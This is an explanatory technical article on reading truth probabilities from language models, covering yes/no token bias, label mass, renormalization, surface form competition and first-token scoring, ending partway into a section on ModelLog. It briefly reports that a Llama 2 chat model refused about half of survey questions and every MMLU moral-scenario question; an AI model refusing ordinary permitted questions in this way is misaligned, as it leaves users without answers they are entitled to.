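# Yes/No Token Bias and Renormalization in Language Model Truth Judgments

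## How is a truth probability read from a language model?

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To get a model's probability that a statement is true, people often write the statement into a prompt, add a question such as "Is this true?", and read the probability that the answer begins with "Yes". This probability serves as a confidence score, which a system can use to withhold doubtful answers and an evaluator can compare with the facts. Such a prompt is a truth-judgment prompt, and the two answers it offers are its label words. Together they form a label pair, such as Yes and No, True and False, or the letters A and B.

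A model may favour one label word over the other regardless of the statement (yes/no token bias), and part of the probability usually goes to words outside the pair. Evaluators commonly handle the second problem by renormalization, which divides the affirmative word's probability by the total for both label words. How much the result depends on the statement and how much on the label words varies with the model and the prompt.

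*If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) points out that the probability of a statement as a string of words captures its surface form, so it need not track how likely the model considers the statement to be true. A clumsy true sentence can be less probable as text than a fluent false one. Asking the model for a verdict avoids this problem but makes the result depend on the label words.

### Tokens, logits and the softmax

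Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole short words, fragments of longer ones, or punctuation marks. Capitals and spaces affect the split, so "Yes", "yes" and " Yes" with a leading space can be three separate tokens. Longer words often span several tokens. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), for example, the tokenizer of a Llama-family model splits the label SUPPORTS into S, UPPORT and S. The probability of such a label is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, because the first token alone covers only the beginning of the word.

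This is one reason evaluators like short English labels. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, found that "True" and "False" are single tokens in all ten models they examined. For each of Hindi, Korean, Japanese and French, at least eight of the ten tokenizers split one or both of the translated words. The researchers therefore scored the English words even when the instruction was in another language.

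For each token v in its vocabulary the model computes a real number, the logit z(v). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary.

The softmax denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when one divides the probability of "Yes" by that of "No", leaving a ratio of exp(z(Yes) − z(No)). A logit gap of 0.81 thus makes "Yes" 2.25 times as probable as "No", whatever the other tokens' logits are. Users can set a temperature T, which divides all logits before the softmax. Values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it.

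The same prompt can produce very different next-token distributions depending on the model's training. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text, so it may continue a question with "Yes", a line break or a second question. Developers turn a base model into a post-trained one by training it further on examples of instructions followed well, and often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human preferences determine the reward. Post-trained models comply more readily with "Answer Yes or No". Some post-trained models, called reasoning models, write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first token is usually not a Yes or No label. An evaluator has to read the label after the reasoning or switch the reasoning off, as Yeom and colleagues did for Qwen3-8B.

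### From statement to number

A scorer first puts the statement into a template. For example, "The Danube flows into the Black Sea." becomes the prompt "Statement: The Danube flows into the Black Sea. Is this statement true? Answer Yes or No. Answer:". The tokenizer converts the prompt into tokens, and the model processes them in a single pass without generating any text. At the last position, just after "Answer:", the model produces one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax converts these logits into probabilities, and the scorer looks up the entries for the label words, "Yes" and "No".

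An open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) gives access to the full list of token probabilities. Commercial interfaces often return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, or for none. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes every response in which neither "True" nor "False" appears among the top tokens. This sensibly avoids calculating a ratio from two missing probabilities, but it also removes the cases in which the model was least likely to use the label words.

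### The P(True) score, then and now

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* and called it P(True). They gave the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and ended the prompt where the choice would come next. P(True) was originally the probability that the model assigned to the letter A at that point.

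The team worked mainly with base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They first tested the models on multiple-choice questions from BIG Bench, a large collection of language tasks, pairing each question once with the correct answer and once with a random wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated, so about 70% of the answers to which it gave a probability of 70% were correct. It was overconfident only near the extremes. The second test was harder because the models had to judge their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, word problems and programming tasks. Answers that the largest model scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

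Calibration in this second test depended heavily on the prompt. Without worked examples, scores were typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated, but with twenty examples they became reasonably calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues observed that additional examples mainly improved calibration and helped much less with telling right answers from wrong ones. This is roughly what one would expect if the examples corrected a general offset or scale in the scores but added little information about individual answers, though the experiment did not test this explanation. When "none of the above" replaced one of the choices in a multiple-choice test, the largest model chose it too rarely, even after seeing examples, which was an early sign that a model can favor or avoid an option regardless of whether it is correct.

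In a quick side experiment reported in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that models looked badly miscalibrated after RLHF. They considered this unsurprising, since reinforcement learning tends to collapse predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three evaluations, but they cautioned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that no temperature could correct, and that some of their methods might work less well on such models.

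Recent results suggest that the caution was warranted. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, applied P(True) in the (A)/(B) format to long scientific answers from instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Many models gave scores near 1.0 almost regardless of the answer, and the scores had no meaningful relation to correctness. Scores from the 2022 base models, prompted without examples, had instead clustered around one half. Yeom and colleagues report a mean calibration error between 0.27 and 0.37 on three benchmarks with ten post-trained models. A model that assigns 90% confidence and is right 63% of the time has an error of 0.27. Changing the language of the instruction, but not the answer being judged, moved the mean error by up to 0.04.

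Phalod (2026) reports a more favourable result in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, which tested five small open models on their own multiple-choice answers. He measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the self-check of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.886, against 0.555 for a confidence score based on the likelihood of the answer text. The same model reached only 0.667 on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. TinyLlama's AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.363, so it tended to score its wrong answers above its right ones.

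These findings conflict less than they seem to. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can rank answers well and still be far off as a probability. The models also judged different kinds of answers, short options in Phalod's study and long chains of reasoning in the study by Müller and colleagues. Even so, the good calibration found in 2022 is not a reason to assume that a current chat model is well calibrated without checking.

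### Label mass, renormalized probability and log-odds

Three quantities describe the distribution over a label pair. We write p(+) for the probability of the affirmative label and p(−) for that of the negative one.

- Label mass is the total probability on the labels that the scorer counts: m = p(+) + p(−).
- Renormalized probability is the affirmative share of that mass: r = p(+) / m.
- Log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio: L = ln(p(+) / p(−)), in units called nats. Zero is an even split, and positive values favour the affirmative label.

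The last two carry the same information, because r = 1 / (1 + exp(−L)). When each label is a single token, L is the logit difference z(+) − z(−), the form that Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) use in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*. Neither r nor L depends on label mass, so a scorer who reports only r or L omits how much probability the label words held.

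Papers also differ in how they compute "the probability of Yes". Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.27, " Yes" 0.12 and "yes" 0.06, while "No" gets 0.18, " No" 0.015 and "no" 0.005. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) defines P(True) as the probability of one label word, without renormalization, which here would give 0.27. Yeom and colleagues take the most probable variant on each side and renormalize, which gives 0.27 / 0.45 = 0.60. Phalod adds up the variants on each side before renormalizing, which gives 0.45 / 0.65 = 0.69. *RBCorr* (2026) also adds up the probabilities of "Yes" and " Yes". *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, implements several versions, one of which searches for a token containing "true" or "false" when the response opens with something else. The same model output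 can thus give 0.27, 0.60 or 0.69, so a published score means little without the rule used to compute it.

### The evidence term and the label prior

To separate the statement's contribution from the label words', it helps to write the log-odds for a statement s as a sum:

L(s) = e(s) + b.

Here e(s) is the evidence term, which varies with the statement, and b is the label prior, which is the same for every statement. The label prior shifts the model towards "Yes" when b is positive and towards "No" when it is negative.

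In the earlier pooled example, the "Yes" tokens hold 0.45, the "No" tokens 0.20, and other tokens the remaining 0.35. Label mass is therefore 0.65, the renormalized probability is 0.69, and the log-odds are ln(0.45 / 0.20) = 0.81. If b = −0.9 for this model and prompt, the evidence term is 0.81 + 0.9 = 1.71, which corresponds to a probability of 0.85. If b = +0.9, the evidence term is −0.09 and the corresponding probability is 0.48. A renormalized probability of 0.69 is thus compatible with both fair confidence in the statement and slight doubt about it, and we can't tell which from that number alone.

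The effect of b also depends on the statement's probability before b is added. A prior of −0.9 lowers 0.85 to 0.69 and 0.50 to 0.29, but 0.99 only to 0.98. With this prior, any statement whose evidence alone would put it between 0.50 and 0.71 comes out as "No". A temperature adjustment of the kind that Kadavath and colleagues tried does not correct these answers, because it shrinks evidence and prior by the same factor and so leaves every "No" unchanged. At T = 2.5, for example, log-odds of 0.81 shrink to 0.32, and the probability falls from 0.69 to 0.58.

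Some commercial interfaces let users create such an offset with a setting that adds a constant to the logit of a chosen token. Adding −0.9 to every "Yes" token has exactly the effect of b = −0.9. Plaud and colleagues used this setting to test whether a hidden probability lies above a chosen threshold, and the model's output matched the equation's prediction in all 4,000 trial queries. However, a model's own preference for a label word may not behave like a constant offset, so the additive form is still an assumption to be tested in that case.

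For a single prompt and a fixed list of statements, the assumption can hardly fail, because one can always call the average log-odds b and the deviations from it e(s). It can fail when someone estimates b on one set of inputs and subtracts it on another, or expects e(s) to stay the same when the labels change. An experiment by Plaud and colleagues gives reason to worry about the second case. They kept the statements fixed and swapped which of the letters A and B stood for "True". The probability of the same verdict moved by 4.0 percentage points on average for Gemma 2 9B, 5.6 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 19.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and 23.2 for Mistral 7B. The labels can therefore have a large effect, but an average of absolute changes doesn't show whether every statement shifted by the same number of nats.

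Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, asked models whether a proposed answer was correct, then negated the question or reversed the meaning of the responses, so that "No" or "False" stood for "correct". Under the additive model with an unchanged e(s), the AUROC should have stayed the same, because a constant offset shifts all statements equally and preserves their order. Instead, it fell by an average of 0.127 across four such conditions, and to 0.593 when "False" meant "correct". A predictor that reads the model's internal state, after removal of the directions associated with the instruction, lost only 0.024. The information about correctness was therefore largely still in the network but did not reach the label words. The instructions were deliberately awkward, so b could still be stable under an ordinary Yes/No prompt,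 but the result is evidence against treating e(s) as a fixed property of the statement that any pair of labels will reveal.

In the worked example, 0.69 became 0.85 only because someone supplied the value −0.9 for b, and 0.35 of the probability had already dropped out of the calculation. Some of that 0.35 presumably went to other wordings of the same two answers, which compete with the label words for probability. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some models are strongly inclined to "yes" and others to "no". The example leaves open where b comes from and whether anyone can estimate it well enough to remove it without also removing some of the evidence.

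## Which other tokens take probability from "Yes" and "No"?

Some tokens other than "Yes" and "No" express the same answers in another form, and a scorer can count them. Others, such as "The", leave the answer unclear until the model writes more.

| Where the probability goes | Examples | What a scorer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling variants | " Yes", "yes", "YES" | Add them to the label word |
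| Synonyms | "Correct", "Indeed", "Wrong" | Decide which words count, then add them |
| Openings | "The statement is", "Sure", "Answer:" | Read further, or change the prompt |
| Hedges and refusals | "Possibly", "I cannot" | Report them separately |
| Pieces of longer labels | "S" for SUPPORTS | Score the whole label |

Spelling variants are the easiest to collect, because a scorer can search the vocabulary for every token that matches "yes" when spaces and capitals are ignored. The prompt affects which variant is most probable. After "Answer:" a model often continues with " Yes", since a space usually follows a colon, while a chat model tends to start its reply with "Yes" and no space. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) accepts an answer letter with up to two spaces or line breaks before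 it.

Scorers must judge which synonyms to count as "Yes" or "No". "Correct" clearly affirms, but "Right" may be the start of "Right now", and adding "Probably" to the affirmative total treats hedged agreement as full agreement.

Models differ in how they begin a reply. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2 chat models always began with a bare space token, and that Gemma 7B usually repeated the word "Answer:" before giving its choice. If we compare the label words at the first position of such a reply, we are comparing tokens that the model was unlikely to write there.

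Post-trained models can also put almost all the probability on one first token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on grade-school maths problems the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B-it gave its most likely first token a mean probability of 0.995, and its twentieth about 0.0000003. When forced to start with a less likely token, the model solved nearly as many problems, so the high probability mostly reflected how it usually phrases its answers. The base model spread its probability more widely, and its accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely first token to 55% with the twentieth. The experiment did not involve truth judgments. If a truth-judgment prompt produces the same concentration, label mass will be close to 1 when the most likely first token is a label word and close to 0 when it is another word, such as "The".

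The probability of a refusal belongs to neither "Yes" nor "No", and refusals can be as common as answers. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model refused 51.4% of the time in a test with survey questions. The same model refused every question on moral scenarios in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

### Pooling by meaning

Suppose the affirmative tokens have a total probability of 0.60, with 0.30 on "Yes" and 0.30 on " Yes", "Correct" and "True". The negative tokens total 0.30, with 0.28 on "No". The remaining 0.10 goes to openings and hedges. Counting only "Yes" and "No" gives "Yes" a score of 0.30 / 0.58 = 0.52, almost an even split. Pooling by meaning, which adds up the probabilities of all tokens that express the same answer, gives 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67.

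The results differ because "Yes" has only half of the affirmative probability, while "No" has 93% of the negative probability. The two methods would agree if each word had the same share of its answer's probability. The log-odds are 0.07 for the two-word score and 0.69 for the pooled score, so the uneven split lowers the log-odds of the affirmative answer by 0.62 nats.

If the shares are the same for every statement, this loss is constant and forms part of the label prior. A scorer may then mistake a difference in vocabulary for a reluctance to affirm. If the model writes "Correct" more often for some kinds of statement than for others, the loss varies and enters the evidence term, even though it is unrelated to whether the statement is true.

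Pooling still leaves the last 0.10 unassigned. The affirmative total could be anywhere from 0.60, if every reply in that group rejected the statement, to 0.70, if every one affirmed it. To narrow this range, a scorer has to let the model finish its replies and then sort them by meaning, which takes far more work than reading one list of probabilities.

### Labels that span several tokens

For a longer label, scorers usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, because a product of many small numbers can become too small for a computer to store accurately. For a label with tokens y₁ to yₖ, after a given prompt:

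ln p(label) = ln p(y₁) + ln p(y₂ | y₁) + … + ln p(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

This sum includes every continuation that starts with the same tokens, even when the word goes on. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, illustrate the problem with "mark", whose token can also be the beginning of "marker". Many tokenizers indicate where a word begins, usually with a leading space, but not where it ends. Only the next token reveals whether the word is complete. The corrected formula is

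p(word) = p(its tokens) × E(after) / E(before),

where E is the probability that the next token starts a new word or that the text ends. The scorer measures E(after) just behind the word and E(before) just in front of it. If a label's tokens have a probability of 0.40, E(after) is 0.95 and E(before) is 1, the label has a probability of 0.38. In a comparison of two labels at the same position, E(before) is identical for both and cancels, so only E(after) affects the log-odds.

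The scorer also has to decide what ends a word. Punctuation should count as an ending, or the correction would discard valid answers such as "Yes." and "Yes,". Pimentel and Meister repeated earlier analyses of reading times and word lengths with the corrected formula. The measured values changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions held. The correction is probably small for short English label words too, though this is easy to check.

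The fact-checking labels in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* span several tokens, so the whole word matters. REFUTES is two tokens, REF and UTES, and SUPPORTS is three. The researchers summed the log-probabilities of each label's tokens and checked that the computation stopped where the word ended. In rare cases the most likely first token belonged to one label while the other label was more probable as a whole, so they recorded both the first-token and whole-label probabilities.

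In a made-up example, the first token of SUPPORTS, S, has a probability of 0.50, and the first token of REFUTES, REF, has 0.40. After S, the token UPPORT has 0.90, and the final S has only 0.80 because the model might write SUPPORTED. The whole label SUPPORTS therefore has a probability of 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.36. If UTES has 0.98 after REF, REFUTES has 0.40 × 0.98 ≈ 0.39, so it is more probable than SUPPORTS even though its first token is less probable.

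### Surface form competition

The best-known account of this loss comes from multiple-choice tests in which the options are phrases. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with options including "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, including "bathtub", which is not an option but is a much more common way of giving the right answer. "Whirlpool bath" can therefore get less probability than "puddle", even if most of the total is on baths of some kind. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition, meaning that different wordings of one idea compete because all probabilities must sum to one.

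In another of their examples, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America. When "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", the model ranks "Canada" higher.

Their remedy is a score called domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI):

score(y) = p(y | question) / p(y | domain prompt).

The domain prompt keeps the format but omits the question, so for the bath example it is "? the answer is:". A rare phrase such as "whirlpool bath" has a low probability after both prompts, so dividing one probability by the other compensates for its rarity. The scorer picks the option with the highest ratio.

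Holtzman and colleagues compared this score with other methods on 16 test sets, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Depending on the model, it was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the sets. On the science questions of OpenbookQA, it raised the largest model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. These models are now of historical interest, but people still use the argument when discussing how to score answers.

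The evidence that competition caused the earlier errors is weaker than the evidence that the PMI score helped. To remove competition, Holtzman and colleagues reversed COPA, a test of cause and effect, so that the model scored one fixed ending after different beginnings. If competition were the main problem, raw probability should do clearly better on the reversed test. It did for some models, but with the largest GPT-3 it scored 85.2% on the original and 83.6% on the reversed version. PMI scored 89.2% on the original. The researchers suggest that the original phrasing was more natural, which may explain part of the difference.

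PMI also helped little on yes/no questions. On BoolQ, where every answer is "yes" or "no", it lowered the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter model from 58.5% to 53.5% and raised that of the largest model from 62.5% to 64.0%. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.2%. Holtzman and colleagues attribute these results to the difficulty of the questions for these models. Their baseline that ignored the question gave the same answer every time, but that answer differed between model sizes, so the baseline scored 62.2% for some models and 37.8% for others.

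#### What the PMI score removes

With two labels, the logarithm of the ratio between their PMI scores is

L(statement) − L(domain prompt).

The method therefore subtracts the log-odds that the model gives when the prompt contains no statement. These log-odds estimate the label prior, much as contextual calibration does with content-free inputs. The method does not sum the probabilities of "Yes", "Correct" and "True".

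In the pooling example, suppose that without a statement the affirmative tokens total 0.40 and the negative ones 0.20, and that "Yes" and "No" make up the same shares of these totals as before. "Yes" then has 0.20 and "No" has 0.187. With the statement they had 0.30 and 0.28, so both score 1.5. The uneven shares cancel because they affect the numerator and denominator equally. But the two answers still tie, while the pooled probability is 0.67.

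Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The answers tie because the statement raised the probability of each by half, leaving the balance between them unchanged. The pooled probability also includes the model's two-to-one preference for affirming before it saw the statement. If the shares change between the two prompts, they no longer cancel, and the PMI score doesn't cleanly measure either quantity.

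Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) raise a related objection in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*: dividing by an answer's probability after the domain prompt penalises answers that fit many questions, because that probability is high for them. They see no general reason why the option with the highest PMI score should also have the highest pooled probability.

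### When can competition change the answer?

Pooling properly would require a list of every synonym, which is rarely available. Wiegreffe and colleagues avoid the need for one by asking how much harm the missing probability could do at worst. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 outside the options. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would reach only 0.45. Competition cannot have changed the answer. In general, the chosen option is safe when

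1 − m < p(top) − p(second),

where m is the label mass. With only two labels, the condition reduces to p(top) > 0.5. A scorer can thus run the test by checking whether either label word has more than half of all the probability, before any renormalizing.

The pooling example fails this test because "Yes" has only 0.30. Failing means that pooling could change the choice, but in this case it still favours "Yes". When an example passes, the choice can't change, but the probability can. The bath example renormalizes to 0.61, while its pooled value could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65, so the number is still uncertain for anyone who uses it as a confidence score.

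Wiegreffe and colleagues applied the test to six models, including GPT-3 base models and the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003. They varied the number of worked examples and whether the prompt listed the options. They scored the text of each option when the prompt had no list, and the letters when the options were lettered. The following averages are for MMLU with one worked example.

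| Model | Mass on options, question only | Accuracy | Mass on options, lettered list | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie | 2.6% | 34.2% | 98.5% | 26.4% |
| OPT 30B | 2.5% | 33.9% | 97.9% | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 4.4% | 38.5% | 98.7% | 41.2% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 3.4% | 38.1% | 97.6% | 40.1% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 3.4% | 34.2% | 99.4% | 54.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% | 65.3% |

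Listing the options almost eliminated the missing probability. For every model, fewer than 4% of the MMLU questions passed the test with the question alone, while between 78% and 100% passed with lettered options. But accuracy rose sharply only for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003. It barely changed for davinci, and fell almost to the guessing rate of 25% for curie and OPT.

Label mass mainly measures whether the model has picked up the answer format. When Wiegreffe and colleagues showed the models a list of options without the question, the options received 67% of the probability on average, compared with none when the prompt had neither the list nor the question. Adding the question to the list raised label mass by only 3 percentage points but accuracy by 12. The model can get the possible answers from the list alone, but the question helps it choose between them. The researchers suggest that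 the question-only format suited curie and OPT because it was closest to ordinary text prediction. These models may also have had trouble matching letters to options, although their accuracy fell even when they had to write out an option from the list.

PMI helped in the question-only format, where the options held little probability. In the lettered format, it reduced the accuracy of FLAN-T5 from 54.3% to 38.3% and that of text-davinci-003 from 65.3% to 52.9%. When the options already hold nearly all the probability, PMI has little competition from other tokens to correct, and its division can remove useful information.

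All six models are long out of date, so the percentages are little evidence about a model from 2026. But the inequality applies to any model, and anyone with access to the token probabilities can check it on the prompt they are using. Gemma4-31B-it concentrates its probability on few openings, which suggests that a current chat model may often satisfy the inequality easily or fail it badly, depending on whether its preferred opening is a label word.

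### Does the first token match the written answer?

A high label mass is reassuring only if the label at the first position agrees with the answer the model goes on to write. Wang and colleagues tested this in *My Answer is C* with six Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral chat models. They took the most probable answer letter at the first position, let the model write its full reply, and used a trained classifier to identify which option the reply chose. On 414 opinion survey questions, the mismatch rate for the Llama 2 models ranged from 66.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. Refusals accounted for part of the mismatch, but a considerable amount remained without them.

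On MMLU, where the questions have correct answers, the mismatch between first tokens and written answers was 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2 model and 9.0% for Mixtral. The smallest Llama 2 scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens. Mixtral's two scores were nearly the same, at 66.3% and 65.9%.

Instructing models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in most of them but did not remove it. A sample answer in the prompt could increase it. When the template showed "Answer: C", the first-token method selected C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2, compared with 32% under the instruction to start with a letter. The written answers were more evenly spread, so the example had shifted the label prior at the first position more than it had shifted the model's final choices.

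When a model opens its answers predictably, an obvious fix is to read a later token. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues read the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. The answers taken from these tokens were slightly more robust to changes in the question, but still less robust than the written answers. Gemma 7B, with a mismatch of 56.8%, scored 50.8% on MMLU by its written answers and 30.2% by its token probabilities.

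The first-token method can be a better measurement than the written answer. When Llama 2 refused to answer the questions on moral scenarios, scoring the text gave it no credit for the subject, while the first-token method still extracted a choice. Someone studying how an assistant behaves would want to record the refusals, but someone studying what information the model has might prefer the forced choice, provided that it predicts correct answers better than chance.

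Cappelletti and colleagues offer a way to keep the low-compute first-token method. They distinguish two failures: misalignment, where the most likely first token is not a label, and misinterpretation, where it is a label with another function, as when "A" begins "A possible answer could be C". Misinterpretation also affects Yes/No prompts, because "No" can begin "No doubt the statement is true". Neither pooling nor checking that the word has ended would catch this.

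Their solution is prefilling, or writing the start of the model's reply for it. After a phrase such as "The correct option is:", a bare label is the natural next token. Across 14 benchmarks, prefilling raised the average accuracy of each of the eight models they tested by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B improved most, and its MMLU score rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. With an instruction in the prompt instead, the score was 70.2%, so most of the gain on that benchmark did not require prefilling. Qwen 2 7B, which already did well, went from 68.9% to 69.1%.

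The improvement was not uniform, as Gemma 7B fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions. Prefilling also changes the text the model responds to, and makes it harder for the model to refuse or to reply that no option is correct. For a truth judgment, prefilling "My answer is:" can raise the label mass but also introduce a preference for "Yes" or "No" that the original prompt did not produce.

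## What does renormalizing over two labels repair?

Even with a well-designed prompt, some probability usually falls outside the label pair. Renormalizing removes it by dividing both label probabilities by their sum, the label mass m. Because m cancels from their ratio, the log-odds don't change. In the example with 0.45 on "Yes", 0.20 on "No" and 0.35 elsewhere, "Yes" is more than twice as probable as "No". The renormalized probability r = 0.69 reflects this, whereas reading the raw 0.45 as the probability that the statement is true would make the statement seem slightly more likely to be false.

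### Which errors cancel?

Suppose the model's complete replies affirm the statement with total probability q(+) and reject it with q(−). The word "Yes" receives a fraction f(+) of the affirming probability, and "No" receives a fraction f(−) of the rejecting probability. The log-odds of the two words are then

L = ln(q(+) / q(−)) + ln(f(+) / f(−)).

If both words lose the same fraction to other tokens, the second term is zero and renormalizing recovers the balance between the two answers, however large the loss. In the earlier pooling example, the second term was −0.62 nats. Dividing by m changes neither that term nor a general preference for affirming, which is part of the first term.

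Plaud and colleagues renormalized every score over the two letters, but swapping the letters still changed the scores. The scores were not well calibrated either. On BoolQ, calibration error ranged from 0.114 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.346 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On MMLU questions rewritten as true/false, it ranged from 0.060 to 0.194 for the same two models. Llama had the lowest error on both sets despite being very sensitive to the letters. This may be partly because the researchers assigned the letters at random for each question, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel when averaged across questions.

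### A probability with a condition attached

The renormalized probability is the probability that the first token is "Yes", given that it is "Yes" or "No". It matches the model's overall tendency to affirm only if replies that open with another word split between the two answers in the same proportion. That assumption can easily be false. A model might reject statements with a plain "No" but affirm them with "The statement is broadly correct", or give one-word answers only to simple statements.

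A scorer can test the assumption by sampling complete replies. Suppose 45 of 100 replies open with "Yes" and 20 with "No". Of the other 35, 10 affirm the statement, 20 reject it and 5 give no verdict. The affirmative share of all verdicts is 55 / 95 = 0.58, well below the renormalized score of 45 / 65 = 0.69. If 21 of the 35 had affirmed the statement and 9 had rejected it, the share would have been 0.69, and the condition would have been harmless for this statement.

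Even without such a test, the probabilities limit what the affirmative share can be. It would be 0.45 if all the unassigned 0.35 belonged to rejections, and 0.80 if it all belonged to affirmations. Renormalizing to 0.69 amounts to assigning 0.24 to affirmations and 0.11 to rejections. In general, the share lies between p(+) and 1 − p(−), an interval of width 1 − m. The renormalized probability r can therefore be too high by at most r(1 − m) and too low by at most (1 − r)(1 − m).

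The following distributions all have the same ratio between the labels, and therefore the same renormalized probability and log-odds.

| Label mass | p("Yes") | p("No") | Renormalized | Possible affirmative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.678 | 0.302 | 0.69 | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| 0.65 | 0.450 | 0.200 | 0.69 | 0.45 to 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.69 | 0.03 to 0.98 |

The meaning of the other tokens hardly matters when the label mass (the total probability of the two labels) is 0.98, but at a mass of 0.05 the renormalized score describes a small and possibly untypical part of the model's behaviour.

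A low label mass also makes the ratio more sensitive to small errors. Suppose a probability of 0.01 counted under "No" comes from replies that begin "No doubt". Removing it raises the renormalized probability from 0.69 to 0.70 when label mass is 0.98, but from 0.69 to 0.87 when label mass is 0.05.

### Hedges, refusals and "unknown"

Some of the remaining probability may belong to neither answer. Given the statement "The oldest oak in Paris has an even number of leaves," a sensible model might put 0.90 on "I", the start of "I have no way of knowing", 0.08 on "Yes" and 0.02 on "No". Renormalizing gives 0.80, the same score a model would get by putting 0.80 on "Yes" and 0.20 on "No". A system that acts on any score above 0.75 would treat a refusal to judge as a fairly confident yes.

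0.80 is the correct probability of "Yes" given that the model answers either "Yes" or "No". But nothing in the statement supports either answer, so this preference probably comes almost entirely from the label prior. Renormalizing therefore gives the label prior the most influence when the model has the least information about whether the statement is true.

The easiest safeguard is to report label mass beside every score. An average for the whole test set can hide statements with very low label mass, since a mean of 0.90 could come from 0.90 on every statement or from 1.00 on nine statements out of ten and zero on the tenth. The lowest values, or the share of statements below some level, are more informative.

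Some evaluators go further and exclude statements with a low label mass. They can use the limits above to choose a threshold. If m is at least 0.95, the renormalized probability is within 0.05 of the affirmative share, whatever the other tokens mean. However, exclusion can bias the score, because the excluded statements are unlikely to be a random sample. If a model is right on 90% of 800 retained statements and would be right on 55% of 200 excluded ones, exclusion raises its measured accuracy from 83% to 90%. The threshold may also exclude different statements for two models, so that their scores no longer come from the same test. An evaluator who uses a threshold should therefore publish the number of exclusions and, where possible, the result on the full set.

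Adding a third option to the prompt, as in "Answer Yes, No or Unsure", gives abstention its own label. Probability that would have gone to "I" or "It" can then go to a token the scorer counts. The evaluator should report all three probabilities, since renormalizing over "Yes" and "No" alone would discard the abstentions again.

But the new prompt is a different question, and it can change the ratio between "Yes" and "No" as well as the label mass. The word "Unsure" also has a label prior. The largest model that Kadavath and colleagues tested chose "none of the above" too rarely, so a low probability on a third option is weak evidence that the model has a firm view. A useful check is to include statements that nobody could judge and see whether "Unsure" becomes much more probable on them.

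The third option is most useful when the system can act on an abstention, such as by passing the question to a person. For a study of label bias, a two-word prompt with the label mass reported is easier to interpret because it doesn't add a prior for a third label.

### ModelLog's alternative

Surface form competition is one case of a more general problem: a perfectly good continuation can have a low probability just because there are many others. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, address this with a framework called ModelLog. It treats "this token is a valid continuation here" as a proposition that is either true or false, and estimates its probability by adding an offset C to the token's log-odds against all other tokens:

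p(valid) = σ(ln(p / (1 − p)) + C), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

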